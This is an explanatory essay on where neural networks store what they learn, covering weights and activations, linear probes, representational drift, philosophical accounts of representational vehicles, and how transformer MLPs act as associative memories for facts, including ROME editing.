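# Where Neural Networks Store What They Have Learned: Weights, Activations and Representational Drift

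## Weights, activations and what it means for a network to store something

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers over many examples until the network can do a job such as naming the animal in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. The network has evidently kept something from those examples, since it can now do what it could not do before, but researchers disagree about where it is stored.

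It is easy to say where an ordinary program stores a rule, because a programmer who writes the rule into a database can later find it there. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) points out that a neural network has no such database. The strengths of its connections determine how it processes an input, and single connections do not generally match single rules.

### Layers, weights and training

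Units are arranged in layers. The input layer takes in numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. The output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are called "hidden". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes how a unit's value is calculated. One unit's influence on another is the first unit's value times the strength of the connection. The receiving unit adds up the influences it receives and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold to get its own value.

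A neural network involves two kinds of numbers. *Weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network processes an input. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. A network with 100 input units, each connected to all of 100 output units, has 10,000 weights but only 200 activations for any one input.

The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output y, with no curve or threshold:

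h = b·x  and  y = a·h

If the weights are b = 2 and a = 0.5, then y = 0.5 · 2 · x = x, and the network copies its input. When the input is 3, the hidden activation h is 6 and the output is 3.

Training finds such weights by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose that a is still 0.3 and the input is 1. The output is 0.6 where it should be 1. If the quantity to reduce is half the squared error, the slope is −0.8 for a and −0.12 for b. With a step size of 0.1, a rises to 0.38 and b to 2.012, and the output moves from 0.6 to about 0.76. More steps bring it to 1, with a close to 0.5 and b close to 2. In networks with many layers, backpropagation calculates the slopes by passing the error backwards from the output, layer by layer. Training sets a target only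 for the output, so h takes whatever value the weights give it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have more parts but still use weights and activations. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector as the start of the token's *residual stream*, a running total that every later part of the model draws on and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries.

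Each layer adds two things to the stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do for simplicity, the computation is

h′ = h + Attn(h)  and then  h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The first addition comes from *attention*, which moves information between positions in the text. Weight matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The closer the match between one position's query and an earlier position's key, the more of that earlier position's value goes into the update. The second addition comes from the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix that usually maps it into a much larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. After the last layer, another matrix converts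 the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Despite their name, "attention weights" are activations. They set how much one position takes from each of the others, and the model uses its weight matrices to compute them afresh for every text.

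### What remains when no input is present

With no input, the two-weight network consists of the numbers 2 and 0.5 and a description of how to combine them. Neither h nor y has a value. A language model with no input is likewise a very large file of matrices, plus the code that runs them.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, makes the same distinction. It uses "parametric knowledge" for information that a model acquired in training and that its weights reflect, and "activation state" for a temporary pattern that normally disappears after use. It adds a third category, the text in the current prompt or conversation, which guides the output without changing the weights. For example, if a user mentions a sister's name early in a conversation and the model repeats it later, the model got the name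 from the text and loses access to it when that text is removed.

This settles what lasts but not quite what is stored, because storing something usually means both that an item persists and that it carries a particular content. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation from its *vehicle*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes vehicles as the internal items that act on one another and eventually produce behaviour, and content as the outside condition that a vehicle represents, such as a curve in an image or the positive tone of a sentence. The dispute is about what the vehicles are, and there are three candidates.

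One answer is the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, claim that information is stored in non-symbolic form in the connection strengths. Fodor and Pylyshyn, their best-known critics, described the machinery the same way in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, calling the weights a network's "only form of memory". On this answer, the small network has learned the pair 2 and 0.5, and everything else follows from that pair and the input.

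Another answer is that activation patterns are the representations. NETtalk was a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to pronounce written English. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that it developed one characteristic pattern of activity across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants. No single hidden unit stood for either. On this view, the weights produce the pattern, and the pattern represents "vowel". Much current research on language models also treats representations as activation patterns. Barez and colleagues define a *feature* as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept and affects the behaviour tied to it. In the small network, the 6 in the hidden unit would represent an input of 3.

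The remaining candidate is the set of relations among the activation patterns. Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word of a sentence, and the hidden activations for nouns were closer to one another than to those for verbs, with "boy" nearer to "cat" than to "potato". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start from different random weights often arrive at similar groupings, although their individual weights and activations differ. Townsend (2023), in an MPhil thesis, compared such relations across networks with different parameters to assess the idea that relations among representations carry content by matching relations among the things represented. In the small network, inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give hidden activations of 2, 4 and 6, and the middle activation is halfway between the other two. Any other non-zero b would change all three activations,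 but the middle one would still be halfway between the others.

### Linear probes, and the gap between decodable and used

Much of the evidence about these candidates comes from one instrument, the *linear probe*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared it to a thermometer: it measures the network at some point without influencing it. An observer records the activation vector h at a chosen layer for many inputs, labels each input for some property, and fits a classifier of the form

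score = w·h + c

where w is a list of numbers as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and c is an offset. A score above zero counts as "yes". Although w and c are fitted numbers, they belong to the observer's tool, and the network's own weights do not move. A probe also registers very little of h. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes, it responds only to the component of the activations along w, and movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

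If a probe succeeds, the property is *decodable* from the activations, but the network may not use it. In the two-weight network, for example, the probe score = 1·h − 2 is positive exactly when x is greater than 1, so "greater than 1" is perfectly decodable from the hidden unit. But the network just copies its input, without using any threshold.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to how probes are trained. Researchers train the network first, then train the probe on a different task, without taking the network's original task into account. A probe can even succeed on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes to an untrained image classifier on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% after the randomly initialized layers.

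In the classic experiment, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*) trained sentence-reading networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help those networks, because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from them with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors. When networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 63%. The probe was a small nonlinear classifier, which can extract more than a linear one, but this applies to both the past-tense and the ordinary-data networks, so it does not explain why their results were so similar.

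To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into features with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and then deleted small groups of features. Deleting 16 features that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. In five repeat runs, the gap between the first two kinds of feature was narrower, at 10.5% against 5.9%.

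A network can also use information that a probe fails to read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but activations at those positions no longer had any influence on the prediction.

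Interfering with activations can also mislead. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), the obvious way to delete a property, replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)·w to subtract its component along w, does not remove what the probe read. The resulting change in behaviour therefore cannot show whether the model needs the property. The paper proposes fitting a new probe to the altered activations, which takes little compute, to see whether the property is still there. Barez and colleagues add that even after a clean deletion, unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the model can do without the information, because the model may carry it along another route.

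### Networks that keep changing

All of this describes a network at one moment, but most networks of practical interest are trained further. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) classifies the changes that can follow by their effect on performance. Learning is change that improves performance on a task, and forgetting is change that worsens performance on something the network learned earlier. *Representational drift* is change in how the network represents a task while performance on that task stays the same. It accumulates over time, unlike noise, which averages out. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) notes that drift is possible because continued training can slowly move a network among solutions that perform about equally well.

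Drift is a problem for anyone who maintains a model, because tests of behaviour do not reveal it. Developers release successors quickly, and each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two within months. An auditor who monitors such models for harmful requests must either trust the old probe or collect labelled prompts, extract activations and fit a new probe for each release. Barez and colleagues report that probes and sparse autoencoders fitted to one *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved during training, work less well on another, and an explanation of a model's internals that holds at one checkpoint may fail at the next. Editing raises a similar problem. A change to the activations lasts only while the model is running, while a change to the weights persists after the session, but further training can alter those weights again.

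The right response to this depends on which candidate is correct. If the content lies in the weights, then the weights are what to track between versions, and a probe is at best an indirect check on them. If it lies in activation patterns, reading a pattern that has moved requires a new probe. If it lies in relations that stay the same when the patterns move, all of the old content may still be there even after a probe with a fixed w and c has stopped finding it.

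## Philosophical accounts of what carries content in a network

Philosophers debated the vehicles of content in neural networks well before large language models existed. Their test cases were tiny networks, such as one that sorts colours and another that labels short sentences true or false. Two people can agree on every number inside a network this small and still disagree about which numbers carry content.

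### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from the ordinary idea of a belief, on which people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either fact would expose the butler's alibi, and people ordinarily assume that there is a true answer about which one Clouseau used. The paper uses the term *propositional modularity* for the assumption that beliefs are separate states, each of which has its own content and can play its own part in causing behaviour.

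The paper then presents a network that seems to have no such states. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight binary digits code the subject of a sentence and eight code the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Training on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network had learned more than a list, since it also answered correctly for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

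Everything Network A learned is stored in 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights from the hidden units to the output unit, and an adjustable offset, or bias, for each of these five units. Every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects the answers to many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represents "Dogs have fur", and that it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition helped cause a particular answer.

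To illustrate this, they trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a conventional database, the extra fact would be an extra entry. The two networks had many widespread differences, none of which corresponded to the fact about eggs. They also argued that indefinitely many networks could store "Dogs have fur", and that their weights would have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. Common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but a connectionist would see the matching networks as an arbitrary collection.

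Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist. They accept that the network has stored the information, but deny that the information divides into one piece per belief.

Shea (2003) points out in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that different random starting weights usually lead to different final weights, even on the same task. Comparing A with B, which were trained separately, therefore cannot show how much of the difference between them comes from the seventeenth proposition.

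A second reply is that the separate pieces may exist but be hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument. They put the burden of finding it on their critics, so this part of the dispute is a matter for experiment.

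Other critics looked for the missing beliefs in the activations. When "Dogs have fur" is the input, the four hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern could be the network's code for that proposition. But a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives, whereas beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a repair, in which the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition exists even when the pattern does not, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but object that the disposition to respond to one proposition cannot be separated from the disposition to respond to another, because the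 same weights underlie both. Nothing in the network would then correspond to Clouseau's using the fact about the train and not the one about the hotel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a further objection, that simple one-way networks like this cannot even model short-term memory and so are a poor guide to human thought. This counts against the conclusion about people, but does not affect the claim about how Network A stores what it has learned.

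### Whether weights represent anything

The appeal to dispositions also suggests that the weights have only tacit content. On this view, saying that Network A's weights store "Dogs have fur" is shorthand for saying that the network will answer "true" when given that sentence. Ramsey defended a more sceptical position in a 1997 paper, arguing that nothing in the explanation of a trained network's behaviour requires treating its weights as representations. A stored rule in a conventional program is a distinct structure that governs a particular step, whereas no single weight in a trained network governs a step, and all the know-how is superimposed on all the weights. In the two-weight network from the previous section, for example, the first weight, 2, turns an input of 3 into a hidden activation of 6, and that explanation is complete without any claim about what the 2 means.

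O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, define computation as a causal process whose course depends on the contents of the representations involved. A hidden activation pattern's content cannot affect the step that produces the pattern, because the pattern is the result of that step and the weights determine how it proceeds. If only activation patterns have content, then content plays no part in producing them, and the network merely associates one pattern with another. They conclude that a network that computes must have weights with content of their own.

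Some philosophers locate a network's content in *structural resemblance*, where one system can represent another because relations among its parts match relations among the other's parts. For example, the height of mercury in a thermometer represents temperature because differences in height match differences in temperature, even though height and temperature are different properties.

Their test case was a colour-sorting network designed by the philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell. It has 61 input units, which take in how strongly a surface reflects light at 5-nanometre steps from 400 to 700 nanometres, three hidden units, and five output units for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 such networks to nearly perfect accuracy and correlated the weights into the hidden layer for every pair. The 190 correlations were scattered around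 an average of zero, so the raw weights had no simple relation to one another. (The order of hidden units is arbitrary, however, and two networks can correlate poorly even when they contain the same weights in a different order.)

O'Brien and Opie then looked at the *fan-in* of each hidden unit, meaning the full list of weights leading into it. For this they trained networks on an easier task, with about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. In a typical network, one fan-in plotted against wavelength had much the same shape as the average red spectrum, another resembled the average green, and the third the average blue. The resemblance matters because of what a hidden unit does with its input. Apart from any bias, it computes

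s = w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where x is the incoming spectrum, w is the fan-in, ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are their lengths and θ is the angle between them. For a spectrum of given length, s is largest when the spectrum has the same shape as the fan-in. Each fan-in is a filter for one shape, and it works as a filter because of the resemblance.

This is a better argument than the usual remark that weights are a network's long-term memory, since it assigns content to the weights and connects that content to the mechanism. The evidence for it is thin, because O'Brien and Opie judged the match by eye, on a task with three classes and three hidden units, and only for the first layer of weights. Those weights correspond one by one to wavelengths, but weights deeper in a network correspond to other hidden units, so they can't be compared with a spectrum. The fan-ins also resemble the average spectrum of a class rather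 than any one of its 25 spectra. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could accept all of this, because weights can represent something without having a separate part for each item learned.

### Points and clusters in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland placed content in the activations. A layer of n units defines a space of n dimensions, called its state space or activation space, and each activation pattern is a point in it. Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur" is a point in a four-dimensional space. In Churchland's *state-space semantics*, a point's position determines its content.

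In the early version of Churchland's account, a point's content depended on its position along the axes. Each hidden unit stood for some small feature, and a pattern represented a blend of those features. Shea lists three problems with this. The inputs that excite a hidden unit often have little in common, so its content becomes a long list joined by "or". Adding or removing a unit changes the content of every pattern. And two networks that perform the same task rarely have the same contents. In 1998 Churchland revised the account so that a point gets its content from both its position relative to other contentful points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

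Shea developed this into a specific proposal that the vehicles are clusters of points in activation space. To find them, a researcher runs the training examples that a trained network classifies correctly through it again, plots the hidden activations and groups the points that lie close together. A cluster represents the property that its examples share and those in other clusters lack, provided that the property is relevant to the network's task. The vowel and consonant patterns in NETtalk, the pronunciation network, are two such clusters. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton trained another network to answer questions about family relationships. It became sensitive to people's nationality and age, although the training data did not state either.

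The reason for choosing clusters over some other grouping is that the network normally treats neighbouring activation patterns alike. If W is the matrix of weights to the next layer and two patterns differ by δ, the signals they send on differ by Wδ, which is normally small when δ is small. Large enough weights can still pull close points far apart, so Shea's claim that closeness guarantees similar treatment whatever the weights is too strong. The claim holds as a tendency, and the argument needs little more than that.

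Clusters also help to explain success on new examples. A word that NETtalk has never processed has an input code unlike any in training. If its letters still produce activations inside the existing clusters and NETtalk pronounces the word correctly, the natural explanation is that the clusters track vowels and consonants. The account also allows for error, as a theory of content must, because the network misrepresents a consonant when the resulting activation falls in the vowel cluster.

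If Shea is right, Ramsey and colleagues' argument about kinds is much weaker, because networks with very different weights can have the same clusters with the same contents. But "vowel" is a category, not a belief, and the objection about duration still stands, since NETtalk's vowel cluster contains no activations while the network is switched off. An account based on activations can identify what represents a vowel during processing, but it has to attribute long-term storage to the weights, even if their content is only tacit.

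### Sharing a content across different spaces

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to Churchland's account from 1992 onwards. They pointed out that brains differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. A point in a four-dimensional space has fewer coordinates than a point in a ten-dimensional one, so it is unclear how the two could have the same content. Fodor and Lepore argued that an extra dimension must add something to the meaning. For example, "wet, drinkable and H₂O" differs in content from "wet and drinkable".

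Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, offered a way round this, which was to compare distances between points instead of coordinates. Suppose that one network has two hidden units and gives red the activations (1, 0), purple (0.8, 0.3) and green (0, 1). Another has three hidden units and gives red (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), purple (0.3, 0.7, 0.5) and green (0.9, 0.1, 0.6). The coordinates cannot be matched up, but the distances can:

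| Pair | Distance in the two-unit network | Distance in the three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| red–purple | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| purple–green | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| red–green | 1.41 | 1.07 |

The pairs come in the same order in both networks. Both place purple near red and green far from either.

The experiments in *How Can I Know What You Think?* and in a fuller paper of 2000 did this with real colour samples from the *Munsell Book of Color*, a standard set of colour cards. Shea reports 627 samples, while O'Brien and Opie report 523. Laakso and Cottrell coded the samples in four ways, for networks with 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and varied the hidden layer from one unit to ten. After training each network to sort the samples into five colours, they recorded the hidden activations for every sample, measured the distance between every two points and ranked the pairs (196,251 of them for 627 samples)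 from closest to farthest. They then correlated the rankings of different networks, with +1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse order.

Shea reports that the correlations between hidden layers were high for all networks with at least three hidden units, regardless of input coding or layer size. Networks with only one or two hidden units did not match the others. The rankings did not agree this way at the input layers, so the hidden layers had not simply inherited their common arrangement from the inputs.

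This answers the objection about dimensions. The number of hidden units does not fix the number of things a layer can distinguish, and Fodor and Lepore's argument works only if each unit contributes its own piece of meaning. The correlations are less clear as evidence about content. The test compares the arrangement of all the points at once and cannot compare one cluster with another. Two networks could also have clusters with the same contents in different relative positions, which would lower the correlation. Shea therefore treats a high correlation between networks with the same task and training examples as good evidence of shared content, but not a low one as evidence against it. A low correlation is more serious for Churchland, because in the 1998 account the relations help to make the content what it is.

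The result may also depend on the task. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned the same five labels for the same colours. When Townsend extended the method to simple face-recognition networks, the relations among the facial categories could vary between networks, and may have reflected artificial relations rather than intuitive concepts.

People's concepts raise a harder version of the same problem. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón pointed out that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, faces, ages and characters. If the position of "grandmother" relative to everything else fixes its content, then hardly anyone shares the concept with anyone else. Fodor and Lepore reject the reply that the two concepts are similar enough, because they hold that talk of similar contents makes no sense unless contents can also be identical. Shea accepts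 that premise but argues that a relational theory can say exactly what identical content would be, accept that two real minds never quite have it, and use similarity to explain why they behave alike. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much similarity is enough and by which measure. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a current literature with many competing measures.

### What ties the structure to the world

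Even a perfect match of relations does not determine what a network's states represent. The two-weight network's hidden activations of 2, 4 and 6 are evenly spaced. Three temperatures, three prices or three dates can be evenly spaced too, so the spacing alone cannot make the activations represent one of these rather than another.

In Laakso and Cottrell's test, the researcher avoids the problem by using the sample labels to pair points in the two networks that came from the same colour card. Without those labels, nothing in the two rankings would indicate that either network has anything to do with colour. The test can therefore show that two networks arrange the same things similarly, but only if those things have already been identified by other means.

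For Churchland, a point in activation space is about red partly because red things produce it. O'Brien and Opie rely on resemblance, but resemblance alone cannot determine content, because a curve that resembles the average red spectrum resembles any other curve of that shape just as well. The inputs to their network were measurements of reflected light, and this causal connection makes it reasonable to interpret the curve in terms of colour.

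On Shea's account, an output unit means "red" because the experimenter decided that it should and trained the network accordingly. The hidden clusters then get their contents from the properties that help the network reach the right output. Shea suggests that in an animal, the experimenter's place could be taken by purposes shaped by evolution or by causal links to things the animal has encountered. On either version, content depends partly on history, so two networks with identical weights could represent different things if they had been trained for different purposes. A complete record of a network's weights and activations would therefore not be enough to determine what it represents.

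### Finding the same vehicle again

Even if the link to the world is settled, one still has to say which property of an activation pattern represents something, and this becomes pressing when someone looks for the same pattern later. The philosopher Caitlin Mace raises this difficulty for brains in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. Several philosophers hold that content depends partly on how scientists choose to describe the brain, but that the vehicles that carry it are real. The usual test of whether something is real is to find it again at another time, in another animal or with another instrument. For a vehicle, this means judging that two patterns are the same, but patterns are always alike in some respects and different in others. In a single neuron, the vehicle could be the individual spikes, their sequence or the average firing rate. In a group of neurons, it could be which cells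 are active, how they connect to one another or where they send their signals. Requiring an exact match is unworkable because connections in a living brain change from moment to moment.

Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* separates two problems about vehicles, the things that carry content. The first is where a vehicle's boundaries lie, for example whether a group of neurons is still the same vehicle after a few more join it. The second is which of several candidates is the vehicle. For memory, neuroscientists have proposed molecules, synapses and groups of neurons.

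In practice, researchers deal with this by *coarse-graining*, or ignoring some of the detail. They smooth sequences of spikes, average over groups of animals, or define a group of neurons by the percentage of cells active in a region. Mace adapts Shea's requirements to say that a good coarse-graining should pick out part of the mechanism, leave out the particulars of individual patterns, apply to other systems that do the same job, and help explain how they do it. Coarse-graining makes patterns easier to find again, but it may throw away details that matter. Two recordings can show the same percentage of active cells even when different cells are active. Mace concludes that the practice is good enough for neuroscience but does not show that the brain uses the patterns researchers find, and recommends a pragmatic attitude to vehicles.

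Artificial networks remove part of the difficulty, because a researcher can record every weight and activation exactly and can change one number while holding all the others fixed, which Mace notes is impossible in a brain. The researcher must still choose the respect in which activations count as the same. Suppose further training moves the two-weight network from b = 2 and a = 0.5 to b = 4 and a = 0.25. The output still equals the input, but the hidden activations for inputs of 1, 2 and 3 are now 4, 8 and 12, still evenly spaced. The earlier probe for "greater than 1", with score h − 2, now gives a positive score for any input above 0.5. The network has replaced the vehicle if the vehicle is the exact activation, but if it is the even spacing, the vehicle has survived and only the probe is out of date. Measuring h more precisely would not decide between these descriptions.

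## How a language model's weights hold facts

A language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention the city, so the link must come from the model's weights. In a *linear associative memory*, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described in 1972, every weight in a single matrix can help store several facts, but each fact is still a separate term in a sum. A fact held in shared weights can therefore have a part of its own, which seemed not to be the case in Network A, where 73 numbers stored all the facts about dogs and fish.

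### A matrix as a memory

Let a list of numbers, the key k, stand for the subject of a fact, and let another list, the value v, stand for the answer. To store one pair, multiply every entry of v by every entry of k and arrange the products in a grid. This grid is the outer product, written v kᵀ. To store several pairs, add their grids:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

To look up the first fact, multiply W by its key:

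W·k₁ = (k₁·k₁) v₁ + (k₂·k₁) v₂ + …

If every key has length 1, the first coefficient is 1, and the result is the stored value plus interference from the other facts. Each fact's interference is proportional to the overlap between its key and the one in use, which is k₂·k₁ for the second fact.

Suppose that the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower (0, 1), while Seattle has the value (1, 2) and Paris (2, −1). The sum of the two grids is

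W = [ 1, 2 ; 2, −1 ]

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying W by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which is exactly Seattle. To turn the result into an answer, take its dot product with each candidate value and choose the highest. Seattle scores 5 and Paris 0.

Now give the Eiffel Tower the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6. The sum becomes

W = [ 2.2, 1.6 ; 1.4, −0.8 ]

and looking up the Space Needle returns (2.2, 1.4), which is Seattle plus 0.6 of Paris. Seattle still scores 5, but Paris now scores 3, so the margin has shrunk from 5 to 2. With many more overlapping keys, the interference could exceed the margin and the lookup would give a wrong answer.

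Training can find a better matrix than the plain sum. For these overlapping keys, the matrix [ 1, 1.75 ; 2, −2.75 ] returns both values exactly. Such a matrix always exists if no key is a weighted sum of the others, which requires that there be no more facts than entries in a key. A memory can hold more facts if some interference is tolerable, because the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong ones.

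Keys can also be free of overlap without lining up with single units. With the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the matrix is

W = [ 2.2, −0.4 ; 0.4, 2.2 ]

Recall is perfect again, and although all four weights now mix contributions from both facts, subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ would delete the Space Needle fact and leave the Eiffel Tower fact unchanged. This is the kind of hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded would undermine their argument. But the subtraction requires knowing the key. The same four weights can also be split into a sum of two outer products in infinitely many other ways, and nothing in the matrix identifies the right one. Some recent methods try to find a split of a whole network's weights without knowing the keys in advance.

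### From the subject to the answer

In a transformer, the obvious place for such a memory is the MLP in each layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second of the MLP's two matrices as the W above. The hidden activations that enter this matrix are the key, and its output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, is the value. These are different from the keys and values in attention. Geva and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that each hidden unit is its own memory slot. The arithmetic is the same in both accounts, but a unit is the slot for one fact only if that fact's key lines up with that unit.

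The usual account of recall has three stages. First, early attention layers gather information about the whole name "Space Needle" at its last token, "le" (the tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le"). Second, MLPs in the early and middle layers convert this information into keys and add values for many of the tower's properties, including its city, to the residual stream at that position. Third, attention at the last word of the prompt selects the requested property, and the output matrix gives "Seattle" the highest score.

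Meng and colleagues based their version of this account on *causal tracing* in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran a prompt normally and saved every activation, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually made the model answer wrongly. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a saved activation at one place, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

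They then edited the weights with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which adds a single outer product to one MLP matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,  with  Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Here k\* is the subject's key, v\* is the new value, and C is the sum of every key's outer product with itself, which the method estimates from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit's direction away from the other keys. In the two-fact memory with overlapping keys and exact recall, C⁻¹k\* for the Space Needle is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the Eiffel Tower's key. Editing the Space Needle's location to Paris changes all four weights, making W = [ 2, 1 ; −1, −0.5 ], but looking up the Eiffel Tower still returns exactly (2, −1).

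*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME's success on real models confirmed that facts were stored in the layers causal tracing identified, as many people had concluded. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, it measured the tracing effect at a layer and the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The two were nearly uncorrelated at most layers and slightly negatively correlated (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Average edit scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

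The residual stream helps explain this. It is a running total, so a strong enough value for "Paris" can outscore "Seattle" whichever layer adds it, provided that later layers can still use it. A successful edit at layer 5 shows that layer 5 can write an answer, but not where the old answer came from. The same problem affects the "knowledge neurons" that Dai and colleagues reported in 2022. To check that a few hidden units held a fact, they turned those units' activations up or down and observed how the model's confidence changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this check does not show whether a change elsewhere would have worked just as well.

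The memory model itself has held up better than the claims about particular locations. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built MLPs directly from a list of facts, without training the stored values by gradient descent. ("Hebbian" refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that connections strengthen between units that are active together, which is what adding an outer product does.) For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, they proved that the smallest margin is at least

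1 − c√(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of hidden units, d the length of the input vector and c a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, which a scheme with one unit per fact cannot match. Garcia and colleagues also found that a positive margin is not enough inside a transformer, because attention delivers a noisy version of the key. When they inserted fact-storing MLPs behind a frozen attention layer, answers became reliable only once the margins were comfortably above zero.

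Any MLP can provably be rewritten as an associative memory over a set of examples. This is limited evidence about what the network stores, because the proof works for any examples varied enough to exercise all the hidden units, including inputs that never appeared in training. The rewriting therefore cannot identify which items the network learned.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Capacity can be measured without knowing where anything is. Naming one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. If a model gives a person's actual university a probability of one half, one further bit is enough to settle the matter, so the model holds about 7.2 bits of that fact. In general,

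bits stored = bits needed without the model − bits still needed with it

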